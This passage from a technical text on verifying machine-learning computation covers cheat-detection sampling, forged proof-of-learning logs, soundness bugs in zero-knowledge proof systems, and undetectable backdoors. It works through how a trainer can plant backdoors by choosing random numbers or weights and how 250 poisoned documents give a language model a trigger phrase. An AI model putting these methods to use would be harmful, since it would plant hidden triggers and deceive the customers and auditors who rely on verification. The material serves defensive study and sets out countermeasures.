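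The openings reveal weights and intermediate values, so the method is not zero-knowledge. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a related approach in which the provider encodes the intermediate values as a polynomial and opens it at points the customer chooses.

### The odds of catching a cheat

Most of these checks are cheap enough to use on a random sample. If a fraction f of the items is false and the customer checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is

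1 − (1 − f)^k

If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, checking 300 random replies has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one substitution. But if a trainer alters one step of a million-step training run, checking 300 random steps has only about a 0.03% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to repeat 950,000 steps.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false item. If it detects one only with probability d, f becomes f·d. A check that detects half of all substituted replies needs about 600 samples instead of 300. To catch the single altered value in a layer of 4,096 95% of the time, the customer would need over 12,000 random paths, which would cancel much of the gain in speed.

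False alarms add up in the same way. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, an honest provider has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 checks. A customer using a statistical test therefore has to judge the evidence from many tokens together rather than treat a single flag as proof of cheating.

Sampling is well suited to catching routine cost-cutting, because a provider has to cheat often to save much money. Penalties make it more effective. If a substituted reply saves the provider one cent and the customer checks one reply in 1,000, a fine of more than $10 per detected cheat makes cheating unprofitable on average. Ong and colleagues suggest a system of this kind, in which providers don't know which replies will be checked.

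A fine won't deter someone who gains far more from one false result than they could lose. A lender might want to change a single loan decision, and a trainer needs only one false step to swap in different weights. A customer who depends on one particular reply should have that reply checked. A training run needs to be proved correct in full or repeated in full by a second party.

### Proof-of-learning, a cautionary case

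Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheap check for training that combined sampling with a tolerance. They wanted to let a company show that it had trained a model itself and had not stolen it. The trainer keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the records in each batch, and the settings. The verifier picks the intervals with the largest changes in the weights, starts from the saved weights W, repeats the training steps, and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the log:

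distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for hardware rounding. Jia and colleagues tested several ways to forge a log and concluded that forging one takes at least as much work as training.

Researchers later produced logs that passed the check without honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included all seven of the original researchers, did this with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed.

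The tolerance made this possible because the verifier accepts every result within δ, including some that no honest training run produced, whereas an exact comparison would accept only one result for each interval. A safe δ would have to be larger than the noise in any honest run and smaller than the error in any forged one. Fang and colleagues found that nobody can currently set such a value, because researchers lack a precise model of how rounding noise affects training. They conclude that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

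The re-running schemes of Srivastava, Arun and their colleagues avoid the problem by making honest runs produce identical results. TOPLOC and the seeded token test still use a tolerance. They have an advantage over proof-of-learning because the checker starts from the published weights and the known prompt, not from a state the prover supplied. But the evidence for them is also experimental, and a cheater may find a strategy that the experiments didn't test.

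### The options side by side

The costs in the table come from different models and hardware, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | What the customer has to trust | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof, for comparison | The cryptography and its implementation | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of reading the text | Anything outside the proved statement |
| Attestation | The chip maker, the signing keys and the published code | Some slowdown | Flaws in the code, and servers that bypass the protection |
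| Re-running with disputes | At least one honest party, who also sees the data and weights | About 2.5 to 3.2 times the original work in total | A false result on which all parties agree |
| Fingerprints of intermediate values | A checker who has the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass over the text | Replies that a cheaper model wrote, and small changes in precision |
| Token test with a shared seed | A checker who has the weights and the seed | One pass over the text, with no extra work for the provider | Very small or rare deviations |
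| Hidden check tokens | The encryption and a precomputed table | Three extra tokens, on top of slow encrypted inference | Skipped work on other tokens |
| Random openings | That a cheater runs a different model and doesn't forge single values | 5.8 milliseconds and 3.4 MB for Llama-2-7B | A few altered values |
| Proof-of-learning | That the tolerance separates honest logs from forged ones | Storing the weights regularly and repeating selected steps | Forged logs |

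## Checking the proof system itself

A valid proof is good evidence only if the equations describe the network correctly, the protocol is sound, and the verifier's code follows the protocol. A mistake in any of these can let a false claim pass, and the customer would not notice because the verifier would still report a valid proof.

### Missing constraints

As described earlier, a rescaling step is safe only if the proof bounds both the quotient q and the remainder r. Suppose a system stores the small network's score at scale 100, so the score of 3 on the input (10, 9) appears as 300. The equation is then

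300 = 100q + r

and the honest values are q = 3 and r = 0, which give the answer A.

If the developer forgets the bound on r, the prover can use q = −3 and r = 600, and the network appears to answer B. Every number in the field now passes as a quotient, so with the prime p = 1,000,003, the prover can choose any of 1,000,002 false results besides the correct one.

If the developer forgets only the bound on q, wrap-around modulo p still lets 99 false results pass, one for each remainder from 1 to 99.

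Ordinary testing tends to miss this kind of bug because developers usually run an honest prover, whose values satisfy the equations whether or not one is missing. Finding the gap requires trying values that ought to fail. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that missing constraints in deployed proof systems have let attackers forge transactions and bypass verification entirely.

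Some tools search for such gaps automatically. One, Halo2 Analyzer, flags values that the prover fills in but no equation restricts. It wouldn't flag the missing bound on r, because r still appears in one equation. A stronger approach is to prove that the equations have only the intended solutions. StarkWare (2026) does this for its blockchain systems. It uses the proof assistant Lean to verify the translation from programs to polynomial equations, and describes the effort as labour-intensive.

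#### Removing checks safely

Range checks also slow down proving, so developers have a reason to remove them. Xue and colleagues studied ezkl and zkml, two programs that turn trained networks into equations. Both use a template for each operation that includes every check the operation might need on its own. Some checks become redundant when the templates are joined. For example, if one layer's ReLU proves that a value is at most 1,000 and the next layer proves that it is at most 500, the first check is unnecessary.

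It's easy to go too far. Suppose a circuit contains three constraints:

x + y = 10, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

The bounds on x and y each follow from the other two constraints, so either bound is redundant only while the other remains. A developer who notices that each is redundant might delete both, and then x = −5 and y = 15 would pass.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that avoids this problem. It works out the range each value must lie in and records which constraints it used to do so. It removes a check only if the rest of the circuit still implies the same facts without circular reasoning. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and 48.7% at most, and it cut proving time by a third on average. Existing optimizers removed at most 0.4% because they analyze the form of the equations, not what the equations imply together.

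The tool guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts no witness that the original would have rejected, but not that the original was correct. If ezkl had left out the bound on r, the smaller circuit would lack it too.

### Leaving something out of the hash

A protocol can fail even when its equations are complete. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hash values, and it is safe only if the hash covers everything the prover could otherwise change after the challenge is computed. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits coined the name *Frozen Heart* for a family of bugs in which developers had left part of the statement out of the hash.

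The small network can show the problem. Its first layer computes 2a − b before ReLU. At the end of the sum-check for this value, the verifier calculates (2 − 3t)·(a + (b − a)t) from the input and compares the result with the prover's polynomial at the challenge t. Suppose the developer computes t by hashing the claimed value and the polynomial but forgets the input. Modulo 101, a cheating prover can do the following:

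1. It claims that the value is 50 and sends the constant polynomial 25, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 50.
2. It computes the hash and gets, say, t = 5. At that point 2 − 3t is −13, so the prover needs an input for which −13·(5b − 4a) equals 25 modulo 101.
3. It picks the input (12, 3), which gives −13·(−33) = 429, or 25 modulo 101.

The verifier accepts 50 as the network's output on (12, 3), although the correct output is 21. If the hash had covered the input, switching to (12, 3) would have changed t, and the calculation would have failed.

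A customer who sends the input is safe from this trick, because the prover can't change that input. Leaving the claimed output out of the hash would put that customer at risk. A language model's output includes a score for every possible token, and the verifier checks this list at one random point. A prover that knew the point in advance could change many of the scores and then adjust one more to keep the value at that point correct.

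In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) call this the "weak" version of the transform and cite several actual attacks on it. Developers can fix the bug by hashing the whole statement along with every message the prover has sent.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

Khovratovich and colleagues then showed that even the strong version, which hashes the whole statement, can fail. They attacked a standard design that combines the layer-by-layer GKR protocol with a polynomial commitment to the witness.

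In the interactive form of this protocol, the prover commits to its witness and states the output. The verifier then picks a random point and checks the output only there. The check works because the circuit can't depend on a point the verifier hasn't chosen yet.

With Fiat-Shamir, the point where the verifier checks the output is a hash of a short digest of the circuit, the commitment, the input and the output. A circuit can compute a hash function, so a malicious designer can build one that computes the commitment to its own witness, computes the point, and produces an output that agrees with the claimed one there but differs elsewhere. The prover runs the circuit honestly, and every later step of the proof is correct. But the claim is false, because no witness makes the circuit produce the claimed output.

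Replacing the hash function doesn't help, because the designer can build a suitable circuit for any hash function, provided the proof system accepts circuits deep enough to compute that function.

In an extended version, the attacker starts from almost any circuit and builds a second one that computes the same function but lets them forge a proof for an input and output of their choice. A lender could have two circuits for the same credit model that agree on every applicant, but be able to fake a rejection with only one of them. Testing the circuits' outputs would not reveal which one.

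#### How worrying the result is

Cryptographers already knew of protocols that become insecure whichever hash function is used. Those protocols were designed to fail, so most people assumed that ordinary ones were safe. The new attack undermines that assumption because it applies to GKR with a polynomial commitment, a design people use.

Khovratovich and colleagues point out that a proof system is supposed to be sound for every circuit it accepts. That includes the circuits in this attack, even though they could be called contrived and no developer would write one by accident. The attack doesn't seem to apply to very simple circuits with one standard form, they say, such as those in some lookup arguments. But they add that circuits containing the hash function are common, because recursive proofs need them. Kaizen's proof for each training step, for instance, includes the checks on the previous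 proof.

For neural networks, the risk depends largely on who builds the circuit. If the architecture is public, a customer can compile it with a public program and compare the digest with the provider's, which prevents the provider from adding such a calculation. If the architecture is secret, the customer has to trust whoever compiled it. An honest compiler would be very unlikely to produce a harmful circuit, so the result is a much bigger concern when the prover supplies the circuit.

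#### Countermeasures

The attack needs a circuit deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash. Designers can therefore block it by choosing a hash function that takes more sequential steps than any circuit the system accepts. This defense doesn't work for recursive proofs, whose circuits have to compute the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra, the company behind the GKR-based system Expander, about the attack, and Polyhedra introduced countermeasures.

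An interactive proof avoids the problem because the verifier draws its own random numbers, but it convinces only the person who takes part. Theorists have built versions of Fiat-Shamir whose security follows from standard cryptographic assumptions. So far these mostly cover computations without a secret witness, so they can't be used for most proofs about hidden weights.

### What a proof assistant checks

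Reading the proofs and code carefully doesn't reliably reveal errors like these, so some teams use formal verification. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a precise language. The user writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof. Either a person or an AI model can write the proof, because Lean checks every step the same way.

The rescaling example could be stated as a theorem: for all whole numbers v, q and r, if v = 100q + r and 0 ≤ r < 100, then q is v/100 rounded down. Lean would accept a correct proof of this. If the user forgot the condition on r, the statement would be false and every attempt to prove it would fail, which could lead the user to the missing constraint.

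A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check of each proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes the kernel as the only thing a user needs to trust, because it would catch an invalid proof from any other part of the system. But the kernel can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself and recommends extra tests when an AI model wrote the code.

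A theorem also depends on its axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. If an axiom contradicts the rest of the mathematics, Lean will accept a proof of any statement. A review by the Ethereum Foundation lists four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. One assumes that a communication feature of the simulated processor is switched off.

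The most common weakness is in the statement of the theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model translated the step into Lean but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false step is technically provable.

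Similarly, a soundness theorem would mean nothing if its conditions were impossible to meet, and Lean would accept its proof without complaint.

### FlashProve's Lean proofs

FlashProve's developers stated and proved its completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge in Lean. Pogorelec reports that they also wrote two verifiers. One is a slow program in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. Both gave the same result on every test proof.

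This agreement is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, but it covers only the proofs the team tried. A cheater would look for an unusual file that the C++ verifier accepts and the Lean verifier rejects. If a lot depends on one reply, the customer can also check its proof with the Lean verifier.

The developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the release includes an interactive viewer to help.

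The prover has not been formally verified, so it needs an ordinary audit. The audit mainly protects the provider, since a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever software the prover uses. If a bug made the prover's random numbers predictable, its proofs might reveal something about the provider's weights and still pass every check.

### What formalizing VEIL turned up

In a similar project, developers at the company Succinct used Claude to formalize the main theorems behind VEIL, their method for adding zero-knowledge to existing hash-based proof systems with about 3% more work for the prover. They had about 30 pages of new arguments to check. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the formalization took one to two times as many hours of human work as writing the paper. Formalizing a proof by hand often takes ten times as long. Dalal is also one of FlashProve's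 developers.

The project found that the paper wrongly described one protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge. In a perfectly zero-knowledge protocol, an honest verifier could simulate its view of the conversation alone, with exactly the same probabilities as in the real one. Here the probabilities differ slightly, so the protocol is only statistically zero-knowledge. Dalal says this makes no difference in practice because implementations then apply the Fiat-Shamir transform.

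Claude's proofs caused little trouble, since Lean rejected the wrong ones. The definitions and theorem statements were harder to get right. Claude repeatedly confused "for every … there is" with "there is … for every", which differ because every lock can have a key that opens it without any one key opening every lock. Claude also defined cheating provers that had less information in later rounds than a real cheater would. A theorem about such provers gives weaker protection than it seems to, and Lean can't detect the difference. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

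*VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents the formal statements in a form that makes this kind of error easier to find. It describes a cheating prover as a set of functions, each of which takes as input the challenges the prover has seen by that point. If a message's function has no such inputs, the prover must fix that message before seeing any challenge. An auditor can therefore check the order of commitments and challenges without reading any proofs.

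Dalal and colleagues say there is no formal guarantee that the Lean statements match the paper or any implementation. The theorems are also about the interactive protocol, so they wouldn't rule out a Frozen Heart bug in a program that uses it. An auditor has to check separately that the error-correcting codes in use have the properties the theorems assume.

### From the protocol to the running program

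Formal verification of ordinary software has also become much cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem.

The project started from the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned the tests into formal statements covering every input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the results apply to 239 entry points and a model of one type of processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs take up about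 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

These proofs show that the programs don't crash or misuse memory. A proof verifier could meet that standard and still accept every file. OpenNET describes a second result closer to what a verifier needs, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published specification.

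Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the widely used Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its reference implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which define the properties and describe how the processor works. The result suggests that a team could connect FlashProve's C++ verifier to its soundness theorem in the same way, although the developers haven't yet done so.

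Without such a connection, an AI model's description of a program may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude's answer was essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same series of tests, leading models wrote nearly faultless syntax, but their descriptions matched the real code only about 46% of the time. As an easy partial check, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results, much as FlashProve's team did with its two verifiers.

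All of this work verifies protocols and ordinary software. The section on robustness proofs covers formal verification of a neural network's behaviour, which is a different task.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a proof system for a neural network could ask its developers the following questions:

1. Who compiled the network into equations, and can the verifier repeat this and get the same digest? If not, what rules out a circuit built for forging proofs?
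2. Which constraints limit each value that the prover supplies, such as a quotient, a remainder or the largest score in a softmax? The developers should be able to remove any one of them and show a test that then fails or a proof that the others imply it.
3. What goes into each hash? The list should include the circuit, the commitments, the input, the output and all the prover's earlier messages.
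4. Can a circuit that the system accepts compute the system's own hash function? If the system uses recursive proofs, the answer is yes, and the developers should explain why they consider those circuits safe.
5. How likely is a false proof to pass if a cheater can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes or more in private? An error probability for a single attempt isn't enough.
6. What exactly does the machine-checked theorem state, which axioms does it use, and who has compared it with the paper? The reviewer should check that the theorem's cheating prover has all the information a real one would have.
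7. Which program gives the verdict that customers rely on, and what connects it to the theorem? A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence than matching results on test files, and the test files should include many invalid proofs.
8. Who has checked that the prover's random numbers are unpredictable and that it never reuses them where the protocol needs fresh ones? The verifier can't do this, and a mistake could expose the weights.
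9. Which version did the reviewers examine? A developer who later removes a range check to save time may reopen a gap that the audit had closed.

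## What a proof of training can miss: backdoors and chosen randomness

Suppose a lender hires an outside company to train its credit model. The lender chooses the data and the algorithm, demands a proof of training, and has experts check the proof system. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for some kinds of model, the company can still plant a backdoor while running the lender's algorithm on the lender's data, as long as it picks the random numbers. The company could then sell rejected applicants advice on which details to change slightly to get approved.

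### What makes a backdoor undetectable

A backdoor in this sense consists of two algorithms. Backdoor takes the place of the honest training algorithm, Train, and produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ close to x for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can tell h̃ from a model that Train produced, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, because otherwise an accuracy test would expose it.

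A backdoor is *black-box* undetectable if testers who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find it. It is *white-box* undetectable if even testers who have all the weights cannot find it. A customer who gets zero-knowledge proofs about a secret model cannot see the weights, so a black-box undetectable backdoor is enough to deceive them.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The first construction works on any classifier h. The company creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and adds a signature checker to the network. The new network treats each input as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature σ:

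h̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In an image, the company can store the signature in the least significant bits of the colour values. A common type of signature has 512 bits, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The signature and the desired answer, which takes one bit, fit in 513 of these values, and none of them changes by more than one step out of 255.

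An ordinary image almost never contains a valid signature, and nobody can feasibly make one without the secret key, so even someone who reads all the weights can't find an input on which h and h̃ disagree. Seeing other people's altered images doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

But someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker. A proof of training can also exclude this backdoor, because Train only adjusts the weights of an agreed architecture and doesn't add a signature checker.

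The proof must also cover the starting weights. If the architecture has room for a backdoor's checker and the company can choose secret starting weights, it can build the checker into those weights, train honestly and prove every step. Training usually leaves the checker unchanged, because gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would affect the loss, and the checker does nothing on ordinary inputs.

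### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable. It uses *random Fourier features*, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the method draws a list of weights gᵢ from a normal distribution and a number bᵢ between 0 and 1, and never changes them. The unit computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Training sets only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the answer is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

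A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn, so the company picks a secret key bk and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·bk is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding bk to any input then reverses the sign of every φᵢ, which reverses the answer.

For example, take the key (1, 1) and two hidden units with the weights (0.3, 0.2) and (1.1, −0.6). Both lists give 0.5 when multiplied by the key. If both bᵢ are 0 and both output weights are 1, the input (1, 0) gets the score

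cos(2π·0.3) + cos(2π·1.1) = −0.309 + 0.809 = 0.5

Adding the key gives the input (2, 1), whose score is

cos(2π·0.8) + cos(2π·1.6) = 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5

This works for any output weights, so the company can train them honestly. Only inputs with scores extremely close to zero may fail to flip.

In the full construction, most entries of the key are zero. With a million inputs, one choice of settings gives a key that changes only 100 of them. The key's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then 20.

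To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the gᵢ line up with an unknown key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems are to find its shortest vectors, at least approximately. They assume that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve both of two standard versions for every lattice. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In the proof, the lattice problem has as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries, so a key that changes fewer inputs is less well hidden.

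A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, here the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one secret direction. Its key can only turn negative answers into positive ones. In both constructions, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference to attack any other input.

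### Why the proof accepts the model

The training claim from earlier, with the random numbers r written out, is M = Train(D; r), where M is the committed model and D is the committed dataset.

If r is a private value in the witness, the company can set r to its doctored weights gᵢ. The proof still verifies, because Train does produce this model from these numbers and the claim being proved doesn't require them to be random.

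Publishing the random numbers r wouldn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish doctored numbers from honestly drawn ones. Committing to r before training wouldn't help either, because the company could commit to doctored numbers. *Training Witnesses*, a proof-of-training scheme from 2026, gives the verifier the full initial state of the training run, so the verifier can check where training started. To rule out this backdoor, the verifier must also know who drew the random numbers.

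The noise in differentially private training creates a similar problem. Suppose the gradients for one weight add up to 0.3 and the noise typically has a size of about 1. A company that wants a total of −0.5 can claim that the noise was −0.8, an ordinary value. It can steer the weights by doing this at every step. It could also set all the noise to zero, which would leave the people whose data was used with no privacy protection.

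### Three remedies

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three ways to stop the company from choosing the random numbers.

The client can supply the random values as part of the input. This is the simplest solution for starting weights, but it doesn't suit privacy noise, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

The company can prove that it sampled the random numbers, r, properly. The proof has to cover where they came from, because a statistical test of them isn't enough. For example, the company could commit to a random string, the client could reply with another, and the proof could show that the company derived r from both strings by a fixed rule. The company can't control r because it commits to its string before seeing the client's. The client never sees r, so this method also works for privacy noise.

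Several servers can generate a random string jointly. Each server commits to a random string of its own, and then they all open their commitments and combine the strings. The combined string has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the strings have a 1, and a 0 everywhere else, so 1011, 0110 and 0001 give 1100. One honest server is enough to make the result random, but the servers need a rule for handling a server that sees the other strings and then refuses to open its own.

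The order of the training data needs similar protection, since Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing the order alone. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses publicly verifiable randomness to select the batches, so the trainer cannot choose them. With 50,000 records and batches of 100, this randomness determines all 500 batches in each pass through the data.

All three remedies work only if the client already knows which algorithm to run. A client who only rents computing power knows this, but many clients also pay for expertise and let the company choose the architecture and training method. The company could then design a training method that plants a backdoor, run it on properly drawn random numbers, and prove that it did so. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it as an open problem.

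### Robust and fragile models that look the same

Suppose a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this algorithm, someone can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, but that has an adversarial example near every input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

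A certificate for a particular input still has value even if the network may contain an undetectable backdoor. Suppose a program reads a network's weights and certifies an input x only after proving that the answer is the same everywhere within ε of x. If the backdoor key moves inputs by at most ε, the backdoored network gives a different answer somewhere in that range, so the program can't certify x for that network. If the program regularly certified inputs for honestly trained models from the same algorithm, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which would then be detectable.

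So if such a backdoor exists for a training algorithm, an efficient program can almost never certify that algorithm's models, even the robust ones. It follows that if an efficient program certifies many of an algorithm's models, nobody can have an undetectable backdoor of that size for it. Any certificate the program does issue is correct, whoever trained the model.

The size matters because a certificate for changes of up to length 1 doesn't rule out a key of length 20. A program that can only send inputs to a classifier can't efficiently certify it, because the signature construction works for every training algorithm. For programs that can read the weights, this obstacle exists only for the kinds of model that have a white-box undetectable backdoor.

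Random Fourier feature models are a poor example of a robust model that is indistinguishable from a fragile, backdoored one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same search must work equally well on clean models, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor. The clean models are therefore not robust to such attacks either.

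### Poisoned data

A model can also pick up a backdoor from its training data. For example, someone can add documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish, and correctly executed training then teaches a language model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. An attack with 100 documents failed.

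Neither a commitment nor a proof of training reveals bad data, and reading a sample is unlikely to reveal it either. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding one.

Re-running the training has the same limit. *SciCheck* (2026) repeats randomly chosen segments of a run on the declared data, and its tests include trainers who secretly changed some of the labels. A re-run can expose that change, but if the wrong labels are already in the declared data, the re-run will reproduce their effect.

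Poisoning has a disadvantage for the attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that backdoors planted this way are probably not undetectable, because there are statistical defences that look for traces of poisoned data.

### Larger models

The white-box constructions from 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any architecture and training method, provided that developers normally obfuscate their finished networks, rewriting them so that nobody can understand how they work. The paper extends the idea to language models by hiding the key in ordinary-looking text. The results are purely theoretical because the obfuscation they need is still far too slow to use. A proof that covered both the training and the obfuscation would exclude this backdoor,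 since inserting it requires the company to alter the trained network before obfuscating it.

Two papers deal with more practical image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to already trained deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants a backdoor in a network's internal representations. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this backdoor survived several defences applied after training, but the evidence is experimental.

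Their own backdoor works in deep networks and again requires tampering only with random numbers. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random table with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this table. The company picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s and draws every row so that its product with z is almost zero. For example, the row (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) gives exactly zero with z = (1, 1, 1). All later layers therefore receive almost the same values for the inputs x and x + z.

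Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, roughly √(m/n). Without z, finding two inputs that collide this closely is infeasible under standard lattice assumptions. In a test with 10 rows and 100 inputs, the key produced values of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. But the planted key in this test was stronger than the theorem allows, so a tester with unlimited computing power might have detected it.

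This backdoor has the opposite effect of an ordinary adversarial example. It makes the network give nearly the same output for inputs it should tell apart, so an attacker could pass off a heavily altered image as the original. A certificate of local robustness wouldn't rule this out, because it only guarantees the answer stays the same.

The theorem requires whole-number inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Ordinary ReLU does not meet the second requirement because it turns all negative numbers into zero. A final layer that reduces many values to ten class scores doesn't meet it either, so the experiment on clothing photographs used a network that outputs a long list of numbers instead of a class.

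### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, but training the model further often doesn't work. The signature checker usually survives, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to make any network immune to gradient descent. The company builds three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Whether the random-features backdoor survives further training is an open question. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) put that construction into practice but did not test this.

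#### Averaging over noise

Another option is *smoothing*, in which the client adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̄ satisfies

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ)·(distance between x and x′)

This holds for every model, including a malicious one. But the client would need σ to be about 77 to limit the effect of a key of length 20 to a change of 1, and that much noise could make the model useless. A company that knows σ can also prepare a longer key.

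Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers all around a chosen input, so that smoothing gives a stable but wrong answer.

#### Asking about other inputs

Their alternative is to query the model on other, random inputs and work out the answer from the results. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To compute 30 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 62, and has the program compute 30 + 62 = 92, 45 − 62 = 83 and 92 + 83 = 75. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, so an attacker who corrupted only the pair (30, 45) has no effect.

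Suppose the correct credit score for an applicant (a, b) is 2a + b, but a backdoored model gives the applicant (1, 1) a score of 40 instead of 3. The client draws two random points on a line through (1, 1), such as (3, 2) and (5, 3), and the model correctly gives 8 and 13. The score rises by 5 per step along this line, so the score at (1, 1), one step before (3, 2), should be 8 − 5 = 3. The client repeats this on other lines and takes the median of the results.

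The client draws the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. Corrupted answers are therefore rare if the model is accurate on average. The client can check that average accuracy on a few labelled examples and doesn't have to trust anything else about the model.

This defence assumes that the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. It also magnifies small errors in the model. With 1,000 inputs, the basic version guarantees a score within 1 point of the correct answer only if the model's own score is usually within 1/20,000 of a point. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for rules that depend mainly on a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but nobody has shown that recognizing faces or answering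 questions follows any of these kinds of rule.

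## Proving robustness without revealing the model

A robustness certificate uses a single calculation on a model's weights to cover every input near a given one. If a company proves that it did this calculation correctly on its committed weights, a customer can rely on the certificate without seeing the weights.

The bank from earlier could ask for such a proof for each photograph it receives. If a customer has changed no pixel by more than ε, the original photograph is within ε of the altered one. A certificate for the altered photograph therefore also covers the original, so the change can't have affected the amount the network read.

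### Interval bounds

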